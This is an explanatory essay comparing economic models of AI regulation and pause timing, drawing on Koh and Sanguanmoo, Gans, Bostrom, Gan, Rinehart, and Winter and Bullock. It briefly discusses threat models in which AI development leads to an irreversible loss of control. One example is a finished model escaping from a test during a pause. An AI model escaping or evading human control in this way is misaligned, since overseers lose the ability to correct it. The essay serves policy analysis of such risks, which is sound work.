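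Koh and Sanguanmoo use "weak optimism" for the dangerous case, where a company is confident enough to continue but less confident than it should be for society's sake. In this case, a little learning can be worse than none. Suppose everyone in the example starts out believing the chance of harm is 55 percent, so the company would not take the step. It then runs a test that catches a quarter of real dangers and raises no false alarms. After a clean result, the chance of harm is about 48 percent, and the company goes ahead. Society loses 0.79 on average, counting the cases where the test stops the company, but would have lost nothing without the test. In this example, any test that catches between about 18 and 73 percent of real dangers leaves society worse off, unless a limit keeps the company from acting on the result.

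### From a quantity limit to a speed limit

The earlier paper, *Robust Technology Regulation* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2024), assumes that people learn only by developing the technology further, not by waiting. The best rule is then a limit on how far the company may go. The limit is fixed if the regulator learns nothing and changes with the evidence if the regulator does learn. Once waiting can also bring news, the regulator needs a limit for each date. Even this newer rule does not restrict how fast the company may develop the technology, because a company that has stayed well below the limit may reach it in one jump.

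A tax that grows in proportion to the scale of the technology cannot replace the limit, even if the regulator sets it correctly for what is known today. If the company grows more optimistic, it will pay the tax and carry on. Small differences in risk aversion can determine how bad the result gets. In one of Koh and Sanguanmoo's examples, consumption rises or falls exponentially with the level of the technology, and society's relative risk aversion is 2. If the company's is 1.6, the worst expected outcome levels off as the technology advances, but if it is 1.4, the outcome gets worse without bound.

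Subsidizing every step up to the ceiling would give the same worst-case guarantee, but it would encourage a company to continue after finding signs of danger. The regulator would then want to withdraw the subsidy partway. At least when the technology has a finite number of levels, the untaxed ceiling is the only rule that gives the best worst-case guarantee against both unknown learning and unknown preferences and that the regulator never has reason to abandon.

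Drug trials already work roughly like this. A company may test a drug on a growing number of people, but it needs the regulator's agreement to start each new phase. Financial regulators have used "sandboxes", which let companies try new products under lighter rules for a limited time or with a limited number of customers. Over 50 jurisdictions had one by 2020. There is little evidence on how well they work. *Regulatory Sandboxes* (Allen, 2025) found that they seem to benefit the companies that take part, but that the studies don't measure whether anyone else gains. The European Union's AI Act requires every member state to set up a sandbox for AI. According to The Regulatory Review's *Will AI Regulatory Sandboxes Work?* (2026), only one of the 27 had one running in May 2026, when negotiators provisionally agreed to move the deadline from August 2026 to August 2027.

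A sandbox with a customer limit caps the scale of use, but it does little about dangers that come from building a more capable system. To address those, the regulator would have to cap development as well. Koh and Sanguanmoo can model either kind of limit, but they leave open where to set it, who should decide and how to enforce it. The guarantee also depends on the regulator's judgment, because a regulator that wrongly thinks harm is very unlikely will set the limit too high.

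### Harms that use reveals too late

Gans's case for experimenting on everyone depends on the experiment revealing dangers in time. Suppose that full adoption would reveal only a share *h* of real dangers before the second period. At a 35 percent chance of harm, full adoption is then worthwhile only if *h* is above about 80 percent. A planner who assumes that all dangers will be revealed, when only half are, expects to gain 0.185 but loses 0.29 on average.

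Koh and Sanguanmoo allow for side effects that appear only after some time, and for later news that changes the meaning of earlier results. A year of trouble-free use at a small scale may look like evidence of safety until somebody discovers what to look for. Scaling up faster does not make such evidence of harm arrive sooner, so the possibility of delayed evidence strengthens the case for learning by waiting.

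People may also find it hard to change course after they have recognized the harm. Gans (2024), in *Regulating the Direction of Innovation*, contrasts leaded gasoline and ozone-depleting chemicals, which governments eventually forced out of use, with gasoline cars and light-water nuclear reactors. People knew for decades that gasoline cars polluted more than electric ones before many drivers switched. The light-water reactor got ahead because the US Navy used it in submarines. Private companies then built on that work, and other designs, including one that was probably safer, fell behind. In both cases, people could in principle have reversed course, but doing so became harder with every year of use. An AI system that runs a company's accounts or a hospital's records could also become harder to replace the longer people use it.

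Learning about harms by using AI does not help if the first harm is irreversible and prevents any later response. In Gans's model, the information is valuable because the planner can act on it in the second period, and human extinction would leave no second period. Laboratory work may not help much either. Koh and Sanguanmoo cite computer scientists who expect safety tests of sufficiently capable planning systems to be either dangerous or uninformative. Gans does not claim that learning by use would work for extinction. The model is about harms like misinformation and job losses, and Gans's draft treats catastrophe as a worry about a different kind of AI, so its case for speed does not answer Irving.

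Koh and Sanguanmoo judge that the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems now seems premature, since stronger systems have taught people a great deal without causing significant harm. But their account of weak optimism is a reason for caution about this judgment. After a record without disasters, a company could be confident enough to continue while a well-informed regulator would still be unwilling to let it.

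### What small trials can teach

In *The Right Way to Regulate AI*, Gans (2024) calls for more small-scale experiments instead of releasing everything at once, to find harms while they can still be limited, and for ways to make adoption easier to undo. The advice is sensible, but it does not follow from the model, where a trial on 1 percent of users has only a 1 percent chance of detecting harm.

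Many ordinary harms are much easier to find than that. Suppose a medical chatbot gives dangerous advice to 1 user in 1,000. A trial with 5,000 users has a more than 99 percent chance of producing at least one case, even if 50 million people might eventually use the chatbot. The next table compares the best policy in Gans's model with a first-period trial that covers 1 percent of users and always reveals whether AI is harmful.

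| Chance of harm | Can use be undone? | Best policy in Gans's model | Its expected value | Expected value of the small trial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | Yes | Full use | 0.92 | 0.72 |
| 20% | No | 69 percent use | 0.43 | 0.72 |
| 35% | Yes | Full use | 0.19 | 0.58 |
| 35% | No | No use | 0 | 0.57 |

The small trial is better in every row except the first, where the planner would adopt AI fully even without expecting to learn anything. In these examples, the need to learn is a reason for rapid adoption only if small trials are uninformative.

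Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, base a regulatory policy on such trials. The regulator decides whether a developer may release an AI system at once or must test it in a sandbox. After a test, the regulator approves or withdraws the system based on the results. They find that a tax on expected harm works less well, because developers disagree about the risks and the regulator cannot observe each one's beliefs.

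Trials are less informative about harms that depend on how many people use AI. We can't learn from a few thousand users what happens to wages when most companies automate the same job, or to an election when every campaign can produce unlimited propaganda. A useful experiment might have to cover a whole industry or country. Gans notes that governments can learn from what happens elsewhere, so each has a reason to let another go first, and the world may end up with too few experiments.

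## Taking time for safety early or late in development: Bostrom and Gan

Gans's planner decides how widely to use a technology that already exists. Companies still building more advanced AI must also decide when to pause for safety research. If they can delay development by a year, they can use that year now to do research with the systems they have, or they can first build something close to the system they fear and then stop to study it. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, argues for moving fast at first and pausing briefly at the end. In most of the cases Gan works out, the best time to pause is at or near the beginning.

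### Counting the people who die during a delay

The philosopher Nick Bostrom takes a person-affecting standpoint, judging each policy by the interests of people alive now. An impersonal standpoint would also count possible future generations and would make extinction much worse than the deaths of everyone alive today. Bostrom leaves that analysis for later work.

About 170,000 people die every day, and Bostrom thinks that a superintelligence with the right goals could cure disease and reverse aging. Building one is therefore less like Russian roulette, in this view, than like risky surgery for a fatal condition. Suppose the average person has 40 years left to live, and that superintelligence would give everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old for good, which means an average of 1,400 more years. Launching it at once then raises life expectancy, compared with never launching it, if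 the probability *x* that it kills everyone satisfies

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

so any risk below about 97 percent would pass. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the limit would be 33 percent.

The more realistic choice is when to launch. Let *m*₀ be the yearly death rate today (1/40), *m*₁ the death rate after a successful launch (1/1,400), *P* the probability that a launch now would kill everyone, and *r* the rate at which safety research lowers *P*. Rearranging Bostrom's formula for the best date shows that a little more delay is worthwhile as long as

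*rP* > *m*₀(1 − *P*) − *m*₁

The left side is the risk that a year of research removes. On the right, 2.5 percent of people die during the year, and each of them loses a chance 1 − *P* of a very long life. The small term *m*₁ is a credit for the ordinary year that people live in the meantime. As *P* falls, the benefit of waiting shrinks and its cost grows, so the best time to launch is when

*P* = (*m*₀ − *m*₁)/(*m*₀ + *r*)

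Waiting is worse for some people than for others. Those who are old or ill may die before the launch, and those whose lives are bad have less to lose, so Bostrom argues that a society that gives extra weight to the worse off should launch sooner.

### Why moderate progress calls for the longest delay

Suppose a launch today would have a 50 percent chance of killing everyone. If research lowers that risk by 1 percent a year, the optimal policy under the formula is to launch at any risk below 69 percent, which means launching immediately. Research is too slow in this case to make up for the people who die while it goes on. If research lowers the risk by 10 percent a year, it is better to wait until the risk is 19 percent, which takes 9.4 years. At 90 percent a year, it is worth waiting until the risk is 1 percent, which takes 1.7 years. The longest delay, about 9.6 years, comes with progress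 of about 7.5 percent a year.

The next table shows how the delay for an initial risk of 50 percent changes as *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* adds assumptions. Each column keeps the assumptions from the columns before it.

| Yearly fall in risk | Basic model | Future years discounted by 3 percent a year | Life after launch is twice as good | Extra years matter less to people who already have many |
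|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | launch now | 29.1 years | launch now | 4.4 years |
| 10% | 9.4 years | 11.3 years | 6.7 years | 8.4 years |
| 50% | 3.9 years | 3.9 years | 3.2 years | 3.6 years |
| 90% | 1.7 years | 1.7 years | 1.5 years | 1.6 years |

If progress is fast, the extra assumptions hardly matter. If it is slow, they can change the answer from no delay to a delay of decades. (One published figure for the basic model is also wrong. With an initial risk of 95 percent and progress of 1 percent a year, the formula gives 31.4 years, not 14.3.)

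The ethical standpoint matters more than any of these assumptions. Someone who cares only whether humanity survives would replace the 2.5 percent death rate with the yearly chance that something other than AI causes extinction. If that chance were, for illustration, 0.1 percent, the best delay with 10 percent progress would be about 38 years instead of 9.4. Bostrom acknowledges that very long delays can be justified from an impersonal standpoint if they make extinction less likely.

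### A short pause once the system exists

So far, safety research has progressed at the same rate every year. Bostrom expects progress to speed up once researchers can work on the finished system, because they can test it in confinement, look for ways it fails and use its abilities to help. Ord gave a similar reason for leaving most specialist research until late. Progress should then slow again as researchers run out of easy problems.

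In one of Bostrom's scenarios, building the system takes five years, and research lowers the risk by 10 percent a year during that time. For the first 3.6 months after the system is ready, the risk falls at 70 percent a year. It then falls at 25 percent a year for one year, at 10 percent for five years and at 2 percent after that. If a launch today would have a 50 percent chance of killing everyone, the developers should pause for 1.3 years before launching. If the chance today is 20 percent, they should pause for 3.6 months, and if it is 1 percent, they should not pause.

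Many of the recommended pauses in the eight scenarios last exactly 3.6 months or 1.3 years, the points at which progress is assumed to slow down. This assumption therefore largely determines the length of the pause. The scenarios show that a short pause is best if there is a short burst of unusually fast progress, but they are not evidence that such a burst will happen.

The same assumption can favor building the system faster and then pausing before launch, which Bostrom sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". If the risk is 20 percent today and the developers could build the system at once instead of in five years, they should do so and then pause for 1.3 years. They would launch 3.7 years ahead of schedule but give up five years of ordinary safety research.

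The length of a pause can also depend on what the developers learn during it. In another version of the model, they initially consider seven levels of risk between 1 and 99 percent equally likely, and they run a new test each time research has cut the risk by another fifth. A system fails a test with a probability equal to its current risk. If the system already exists and progress eventually slows to 5 percent a year before almost stopping, testing lengthens the average pause from 3.9 to 5.1 years. If progress slows to 10 percent instead, testing shortens the average pause from 6.3 to 4.2 years, because the developers can launch early after good results. As in Webster's climate examples, the prospect of learning can change the decision in either direction.

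Bostrom is more doubtful about pauses as governments might carry them out. A pause that comes too early may seem pointless and make people less willing to stop when it matters. AI development could move into military programs or less cooperative countries, and a temporary ban could become permanent. Chips and algorithms may keep improving during a pause, so that AI advances explosively once it ends. A pause has the fewest of these problems when a leading company uses some of its lead over rivals to take extra precautions. Such a pause needs no new regulator, and it ends by itself when a competitor catches up. But Bostrom puts the current lead at only a few months.

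### Objections to Bostrom's calculation

One critic points out that in these models, a 97 percent chance of killing everyone is no worse than certainly killing 97 percent of people so that the rest can live for 1,400 years. Most people would find the second option horrible. The first is worse still for anyone who cares even slightly about future generations, because the second leaves survivors who could have descendants.

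Bostrom replied that the 97 percent figure shows only when a launch would raise life expectancy, not what risk is acceptable, and that the later models include some of what the simplest one omits. Killing people chosen at random may also be morally different from allowing a technology to develop, even if the expected numbers are the same. The critic answered that the more elaborate models can also recommend launching at a high risk. In the basic timing model, for example, if the risk starts at 50 percent and falls by 5 percent a year, the best time to launch is after about nine years, when the chance that everyone dies is still 32 percent.

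The reply about killing people at random is reasonable, but it does not address the point about future generations. The models exclude future generations, so the results cannot show that an early launch is best for someone who counts them. Bostrom does not claim otherwise, and he says that the analysis does not by itself support any particular policy.

The critic also suspected that the launch would never happen. If the model recommends a three-year delay, someone who reruns it a year later might get the same answer, since the people alive then would also have about 40 years left. This is a mistake in the basic model, because a year of research has lowered the risk by then and the remaining delay is two years. But Bostrom also worries that real decision-makers could keep putting off the launch. If the people in charge are always young and healthy enough to prefer waiting, each new group may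 find its own reasons to delay.

### Gan's company divides its computing power

In Bostrom's model, AI does no harm until somebody launches it, so it is safe to build and safe to keep in a laboratory for a year. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, drops both assumptions.

The model follows a leading AI company from the point where AI can fully automate software engineering to the point where it outperforms top human experts at almost every mental task. Capability, *F*, rises from 0 to 1 over this period. The company divides its computing power, *K*, among customers, capability research and safety research, and *K* doubles every six months. If *x* is the share that goes to capability research and *s* the share that goes to safety research, then

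*F*′ = φ(*F*) × √(*xK*)

*S*′ = σ(*F*) × *y*(*s*)

where *S* is the stock of safety knowledge and the prime marks mean change per month. φ grows tenfold over the period because better AI speeds up AI research. σ is the productivity of safety research, which nobody knows. The function *y* gives diminishing returns, so raising the safety share from the usual 5 percent to 100 percent makes knowledge grow only 2.7 times as fast.

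Capability and knowledge together determine the hazard of losing control of AI irreversibly:

λ = [ *h*(*F*) + *k*(*F*) × *F*′ ] × *e*^(−*S*)

The first term in the brackets is the danger of operating the current model for a month. The second is the danger of moving to a stronger model, and it depends on how far capability advances. Safety knowledge reduces both in the same proportion. The total hazard over the whole period is *H*, and the probability of catastrophe is 1 − *e*^(−*H*).

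The main inputs are judgments by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan stresses that they are not estimates. At full speed, the period lasts 18 months and has a 75 percent probability of catastrophe, which corresponds to *H* = 1.386. The group thinks strict safety rules could lower the probability to about 40 percent. Gan treats those rules as a 12-month pause at the start and calculates that, to produce that result, a month of safety research at the usual share would have to remove 8.3 percent of all later danger.

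Capability rises slowly for a year and then accelerates, covering the upper half of its range in the last three months. Those three months contain three-quarters of the total hazard. The hazard rate rises from 0.005 to 1.2 a month, and at the final rate a catastrophe within the next month would be about 70 percent likely.

### What a month's pause is worth

Suppose the company briefly pauses capability research at date *t* and then continues exactly as it would have done. Let *A* be the hazard remaining at *t*, *m* the safety knowledge gained per month of pause, and *w* the monthly hazard of the model the company already has.

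During a pause of *d* months, where *d* is small, the company runs an extra hazard of *wd*. It also gains *md* of knowledge, which multiplies all later hazard by *e*^(−*md*), or approximately 1 − *md*, and so removes about *mAd*. The net reduction in hazard per month of pause is therefore

*v* = *mA* − *w*

This has the same form as the rule for Bostrom's basic model, which compares the benefit of research with the danger of waiting. The danger in Bostrom's rule is that people die of ordinary causes while they wait, whereas in Gan's it comes from the AI that already exists.

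At the start, *v* is 0.086 × 1.386 − 0.002, or 0.117. The next table applies Gan's formulas to later dates, assuming the usual amount of safety research during the pause.

| Month | Hazard still ahead (*A*) | Hazard removed by a month's research (*mA*) | Hazard of waiting a month (*w*) | Value of a month's pause (*v*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.39 | 0.119 | 0.002 | 0.117 |
| 12 | 1.23 | 0.106 | 0.018 | 0.088 |
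| 15 | 1.05 | 0.090 | 0.051 | 0.039 |
| 17 | 0.66 | 0.057 | 0.183 | −0.126 |

The value of pausing becomes negative at month 15.9. By then, the company has a dangerous model, and there is less future danger for new knowledge to reduce. If the company also moves its capability researchers' computing power into safety research during the pause, knowledge grows 2.16 times as fast, so a month's pause is worth 0.255 at the start and the value stays positive until month 16.7. If it gives all its computing power to customers instead, it still learns something from watching its models in use, but pausing adds danger from month 14.8.

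A long pause lowers the total hazard *H* somewhat less per month than a short one, because each month's research leaves less danger for the next month's research to remove. A pause of δ months lowers *H* by *v*(1 − *e*^(−*m*δ))/*m*. With the usual safety share, a 12-month pause at the start lowers *H* by 0.875, to 0.511, and the probability of catastrophe to 40 percent. Gan chose the productivity of research to give this result, so it is not a prediction.

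The size of the danger does not affect the sign of *v*. If the full-speed probability of catastrophe were 5 percent instead of 75, *A* and *w* would shrink in the same proportion, so a pause before month 15.9 would still reduce the danger and a later one would still increase it. A skeptic and a pessimist can therefore agree on when to pause, though they may still disagree on whether the pause is worth its downsides, which *v* does not include.

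Combining the two models gives a rough estimate of how low the risk must fall before the deaths during a further delay outweigh the benefit of waiting. Removing 8.3 percent of the risk each month removes 64 percent a year. If progress is that fast and the current AI model poses no danger, the best choice under Bostrom's basic formula is to wait until the risk is about 2.3 percent. Starting from 75 percent, that would take about 3.4 years. Even someone who counts every death during the delay would then want to wait longer than the 12 months Gan considers.

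### More productive research and fading knowledge

Two changes to the model could favor a later pause. Safety research may become more productive as AI improves, as Bostrom expects, and methods developed for weak models may not work on strong ones. Gan represents fading by letting the company lose some of its knowledge whenever capability advances:

*S*′ = σ(*F*) × *y*(*s*) − *dF*′*S*

Here *d* is the rate of loss. At *d* = ln 2, half of what the company knows at the start is still useful at the end.

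Gan then compares starting dates for a 12-month pause in which the computing power used for capability research goes to safety instead. In every case, the probability of catastrophe is 75 percent if development proceeds at full speed.

| Productivity of safety research by the end | Early knowledge still useful at the end | Best month to start | Reduction if the pause starts at once | Reduction if it starts at the best time |
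|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | All | 0 | 60.2 points | 60.2 points |
| Tripled | All | 0 | 59.8 points | 59.8 points |
| Unchanged | Half | 2.1 | 44.4 points | 44.4 points |
| Tripled | Half | 9.2 | 44.8 points | 47.9 points |

Pausing at once is best even if research eventually becomes three times as productive, as long as the knowledge lasts. Productivity rises with capability, which grows slowly at first, so by month 9.2 research is only about 22 percent more productive than at the start. A pause at the start already removes about 89 percent of the later danger, so the extra productivity could remove little more, and a company that waits for it has no protection in the meantime.

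Fading alone moves the best date for a pause to month 2.1, but the improvement is only 0.03 points. With both changes, a later pause is clearly better. A pause in month 9.2 removes about 79 percent of the danger from the final models, compared with about 67 percent for a pause at the start, and lowers the probability of catastrophe to 27 percent instead of 30.

Pausing too late is also a worse mistake than pausing too early. A company that pauses at once loses 3.1 points if the last row of the table is correct. One that waits until month 9.2 loses about 9 points if the first row is correct, because the pause then lowers the probability by only about 51 points. Someone who considers these two cases equally likely should pause at once.

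Early pauses do less well if AI develops more slowly. When Gan stretches the full-speed period to 36 months, fading alone moves the best date from month 2.1 to month 21.3, and fading combined with tripled productivity moves it to month 26.1. With both, the best pause lowers the probability by 50 points, compared with 43.8 for an immediate pause.

Gan calls an early pause "learning first", meaning that the company does safety research first and builds up knowledge that makes later models safer. This differs from learn-then-act because whoever sets the company's policy has to choose it without knowing how productive safety research is.

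### Why Bostrom pauses later than Gan

Bostrom assumes a much larger jump in the productivity of safety research than Gan does. In Bostrom's scenarios, progress is 11 to 23 times as fast just after the system is finished as it was before, while Gan considers only a tripling over the whole period. By Gan's formula, a short pause in month 17 would be worth as much as one at the start if research had become a little more than five times as productive by then. If the jump is as large as Bostrom assumes and comes before the company has taken most of the risk, a late pause is better in both models.

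They also differ on whether it is safe to keep a finished system without releasing it. During Bostrom's pause, the main danger is ordinary mortality, about 0.2 percent a month. One variant doubles the death rate, in case systems that are almost as capable make the world more dangerous, which shortens the pause. At the end of Gan's full-speed period, continuing to operate the strongest model carries a hazard of 0.6 a month, or about a 45 percent chance of losing control within the month. A company that can shut a model down, or study it in complete isolation, is closer to Bostrom's case. Gan's case fits better if the model is already serving customers or running the company's research, or if it might escape from a test.

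Finally, Bostrom's developers still face all of the danger when they pause, because nothing goes wrong before the launch. In Gan's model, half of the danger at full speed comes from the steps to stronger models, and safety knowledge gained after a step cannot make that step safer. But Gan's main scenario assumes that the danger ends when the final model is complete. In versions where the danger continues, late delay does better, because what the company learns at the end reduces the danger that follows.

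### Promising both safety and speed

A regulator may want to promise the public that the danger will stay below some limit, and promise industry that the country will not fall behind a rival. Gan asks when the regulator can keep both promises without knowing how productive safety research is. The **risk ceiling** is a hazard of 0.0492 a month for three companies together, or about 1.6 percent each. The **development deadline** allows each level of capability to arrive at most 12 months late, which is roughly how long the AI Futures Project thinks a rival would need to catch up if the leader stopped.

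Without any safety knowledge, the final model would have a hazard of 2.82 a month, about 57 times the ceiling. The company therefore needs enough knowledge to halve the hazard about 5.8 times. If it put all of its computing power into safety research, each halving would take 2.9 months, and all of them about 17 months. The deadline allows 30 months (18 at full speed plus 12 of delay). If research is less than 0.57 times as productive as the AI Futures Project's judgments imply, no policy can meet both the ceiling and the deadline, because even 30 months of nothing but safety research would be too short.

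A company also has to develop the AI, so a productivity of 0.57 may not be enough. Gan describes a policy that works if productivity is at least 0.69. The company does only safety research for 12 months, then follows the original development schedule a year late. Its computing power quadruples during that year, so it can then do the same capability research with an eighth of its total instead of half, and it uses the rest for safety. The probability of catastrophe is 8 percent at a productivity of 0.69, and 2 percent if research is as productive as assumed. Customers get nothing for 30 months, but the company loses only 13 percent of the value of its services over five years because those services grow so quickly.

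The ceiling can change the best date for a pause. When productivity triples and half of the early knowledge fades, a 12-month pause meets a looser ceiling of 0.15 a month only if it starts between months 13.5 and 15.8. An earlier start leaves the final models too dangerous, and after month 15.8 the company has already exceeded the ceiling. The best permitted date is month 13.5, when the pause lowers the probability of catastrophe by 43.2 percentage points, compared with 47.9 at the best date without a ceiling. With the original ceiling of 0.0492, no 12-month pause of this kind is enough.

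A monthly ceiling can also do harm if safety research is weak. The company then has to develop AI more slowly to stay within the limit, and a low hazard over several years can add up to more total risk than a brief high one. If research were a quarter as productive as assumed, with the probability of catastrophe at full speed held at 75 percent, Gan's ceiling would delay development by 52 months and raise the probability of catastrophe by 20 percentage points. Gan finds that fixed rules, such as a minimum share of computing power for safety research, still lower the probability in this case without missing the deadline.

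An early pause can reduce the danger even if the research achieves nothing. The company's computing power keeps growing while it waits, so it passes through the most dangerous levels of capability faster afterward. In this case, a 12-month pause at the start lowers the probability of catastrophe by 4.7 percentage points, while one that starts in month 15 raises it by 7.7. This result depends on the assumption that moving to a stronger model quickly is no more dangerous than moving slowly. If rapid steps are more dangerous, the extra computing power creates the problem Bostrom warned about, in which a pause ends with an explosive advance.

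### How productive is safety research?

Nobody has measured how much a month of safety research reduces the danger from later AI. Dario Amodei argues that today's models make such research far more productive than it was a few years ago. Gan sees this as a reason for optimism but not as an estimate a regulator could use. If research has just become much more productive and will not improve much further, that is a reason to pause now, but if it will keep improving quickly, that may be a reason to pause later.

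In Gan's model, an early pause is worthwhile even if research is not very productive. At the start, *mA* exceeds *w* as long as research is at least 2 percent as productive as assumed, because the first models are not very dangerous. The size of the benefit is far less certain. If research were a quarter as productive as assumed, a 12-month pause at the start would lower the probability of catastrophe from 75 percent to about 56 percent, instead of to 15 percent.

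Counting solved problems is not enough to measure productivity in this sense, because researchers might fix every known fault in today's models and still do little about the danger from later ones. The faults might not be the dangerous ones, or the fixes might stop working as capability rises. A more useful experiment would apply a method developed on one generation of models to the next and record how much of the benefit remains. It could not measure the danger of losing control directly, but it would show how quickly safety knowledge fades. In Gan's table, that rate changes the best date more than a tripling of productivity does.

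Better evidence would also let the regulator keep its promises while losing less of the value of services. If the regulator can rule out only productivity below 0.69, Gan's policy loses 13 percent of the value of five years of services. If it can rule out anything below the assumed value, the company can start with 7.5 months of safety research instead of 12 and keep serving customers during later development, which reduces the loss to 4.1 percent.

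## Is waiting to regulate AI a valuable option? Rinehart, Winter and Bullock

Gan's regulator can enforce a risk ceiling only if it can measure the risk and has the legal power to stop a company that exceeds the ceiling. Researchers disagree about whether the US government should acquire these abilities now, and both sides appeal to option value. Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, wants legislatures to wait before passing AI laws. Christoph Winter and Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI also oppose strict rules for now, but they think the government must use the time to prepare or it will have no good choices left.

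### Rinehart: a law passed now uses up an option

Rinehart (2025), in *The Value of Waiting*, responds to the common complaint that law moves too slowly for AI. A legislature is much like the company that can postpone building its factory. It can regulate now or wait until it sees where the problems are. A law that looks worthwhile by itself may not be worth passing yet, because passing it gives up some of the legislature's flexibility.

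Waiting to regulate AI does less damage if existing laws already cover most of the harm. In a companion article, *The Best AI Law May Be One That Already Exists* (2025), Rinehart counts more than 500 federal advisories, notices and other actions that apply to AI. For example, the Justice Department won a case against Meta over bias in housing advertisements, and the Federal Trade Commission reached a settlement with the pharmacy chain Rite Aid over an unfair algorithm. A Texas bill of the time would have made AI developers write lengthy risk documents and update them after every substantial change to a model, and the leading language models change almost monthly. Rinehart would rather see legislators close gaps in existing law and concentrate on harms that have already occurred.

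Rinehart concedes that the government's flexibility looks like legal uncertainty to the companies. By Pindyck's reasoning, a company that doesn't know which rules are coming has a reason to put off investments it can't recover, so waiting to regulate has a downside even if AI proves harmless. Rinehart replies that badly drafted state laws could be worse than the uncertainty. That is plausible for the Texas bill but may not hold for other laws.

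The argument works best for harms like discrimination and fraud, where courts can compensate the victims and legislators can learn from the first cases. On existential risks, Rinehart says only that they are a federal matter and that detection is more important than prevention. But detection requires people who can test the most advanced models, and once they find a danger, someone needs the power and time to respond.

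### Winter and Bullock: the option has to be paid for

In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock (2026) assume that AI systems might bring a change as large as the Industrial Revolution within ten years, and that nobody knows what such systems will be able to do or how best to govern them. They also assume that a technology with such large military uses will eventually need some government oversight, and that building institutions that can provide it takes years. They conclude that a government that starts preparing only once the danger is obvious will probably be too late for a measured response.

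Winter and Bullock share Rinehart's worry about premature rules. Congress passed a law about home taping in 1992, and the personal computer soon made most of it obsolete. California's SB 1047, a safety bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Within months, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading model, built on an earlier model whose final training run apparently cost less than $6 million. Winter and Bullock would let an agency update such definitions, and they like conditional rules that take effect only when a specified event occurs.

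For now, Winter and Bullock mostly want the government to gain information and expertise. Companies would report safety test results to the government and publish their safety policies, and independent auditors would check them. Employees who reported serious dangers would have legal protection. The government would test models itself, help companies protect their models from theft and recruit a reserve of outside experts for emergencies. Winter and Bullock think this would hardly burden the industry. A reporting rule that the Biden administration proposed would have required about five companies to send one email every few months.

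They also use option value to argue against promising not to regulate. In 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposed moratorium on state AI laws, which in one version would have lasted ten years. Congress passed only 27 laws in 2023, so it would have been unlikely to reverse the moratorium or replace the state laws with federal ones. Rinehart's argument for keeping choices open is therefore also an argument against a long moratorium.

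Waiting, preparing and committing are also the three choices in Tewari's *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), an investor's model of companies adopting AI. A company can deploy AI fully, wait a period, or run a pilot that costs *p* and builds skills for a later deployment. If its skill is *k*, the quality of the later technology is *M* and full deployment costs *I*, waiting is worth

*W* = δ E[ max(*AkM* − *I*, 0) ]

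and a pilot that adds *ℓ* to the company's skill is worth

*P* = −*p* + δ E[ max(*A*(*k* + *ℓ*)*M* − *I*, 0) ]

where *A* measures how much the use of AI is worth to the company and δ discounts the future. The pilot beats waiting exactly when the expected value of the added skill is more than *p*. The skill pays off only if the company later deploys, just as regulatory expertise pays off mainly if the government later has something to regulate.

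An invented example shows how this could work for AI law. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that AI is dangerous, in which case it would do $1,000 billion of harm. A strict law costs the economy $20 billion. If the legislature passes it now, knowing little about what to require, the law prevents 30 percent of the harm. A law passed after the danger becomes clear prevents 60 percent, if it comes in time. Preparing costs $2 billion and raises the government's chance of acting in time from 20 percent to 70 percent.

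| Policy (expected cost in $ billion) | Danger has probability 10% | Danger has probability 1% |
|---|---|---|
| No law, now or later | 100 | 10 |
| Strict law now | 90 | 27 |
| Wait without preparing | 88.4 | 8.8 |
| Prepare and wait | 61.4 | 7.9 |

Waiting beats a strict law now in both columns, as Rinehart would expect. But if the danger is put at 10 percent, a government that waits without preparing saves only $11.6 billion compared with never passing a law, while one that prepares saves $38.6 billion. A skeptic who puts the danger at 1 percent should also favor preparing, but by a small margin. These results depend on how much preparation improves the chance of acting in time. To be worthwhile, it has to raise that chance by about 3.4 percentage points at 10 percent danger and by 34 points at 1 percent.

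### Is almost any public expense justified?

Winter and Bullock go much further than the example. They think a government should set practically no limit on the money, work and political influence it puts into preparing. They argue that even if a measure has a 95 percent chance of being a waste, the 5 percent chance of some positive impact would justify it a thousand times over.

For that to be true, success has to be worth 20,000 times the cost, which is far more than "some positive impact." A $2 billion program would have to produce $40 trillion of benefit, about a third of what the world produces in a year.

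The program in the example also has a 95 percent chance of achieving nothing, because it makes a difference only if the danger is real (10 percent) and the law comes in time because of the preparation (half of those cases). When it makes a difference, it saves $580 billion, so its expected benefit is $29 billion, or 14.5 times its cost. That is an excellent investment, and if human extinction were at stake, the ratio could well exceed a thousand.

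A high return on the first $2 billion doesn't justify an unlimited budget. If a second $2 billion raised the chance of acting in time only from 70 to 72 percent, it would be worth about $1.2 billion and the government should not spend it. Larger stakes would justify more spending, but the government would run short of capable people before it ran short of money. Winter and Bullock note that private pay can exceed government salaries many times over, and Bullock (2026) mentions ten-figure offers from Meta. An agency that outbids a laboratory for a safety researcher also loses the research that person would have done there. If nearly every measure with a small chance of helping passes the test, a government can't use the test to decide which measures to fund first.

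Winter and Bullock resist similar reasoning from advocates of strict precaution, who argue that even a tiny chance of infinite harm outweighs any finite benefit. They reply that AI's benefits might be just as large, since it could help prevent a pandemic or a nuclear war. Their case for spending therefore holds only for measures that barely slow innovation. Current budgets for those measures are probably far below the point where more money would be useless. The UK's AI Security Institute gets about ten times as much funding as its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

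Some critics fear that a government with the capacity to regulate will use it too readily. Winter and Bullock accept that this could happen and rely on elected officials to prevent it. Suppose that, in the example, preparation sometimes led the government to impose a $20 billion law when there was no danger. If the probability of danger is 10 percent, preparing is still better than waiting unprepared, even if the government imposes the law in every harmless case. If the probability is 1 percent, preparing is worse if the government does so in more than about 4.5 percent of harmless cases. Someone who thinks the danger is unlikely and distrusts regulators can therefore reasonably oppose even cheap preparation.

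### The withdrawal of two AI models in June 2026

A decision that someone can postpone is a real option only if it meets three conditions, which Tewari repeats from the management scholars Adner and Levinthal: a credible right to act later, a limit on what one can lose in the meantime, and a meaningful decision at the end. For a regulator, the last condition requires information that arrives while the regulator can still use it. The US government's late action against a commercial AI model in June 2026 gives some evidence on each condition.

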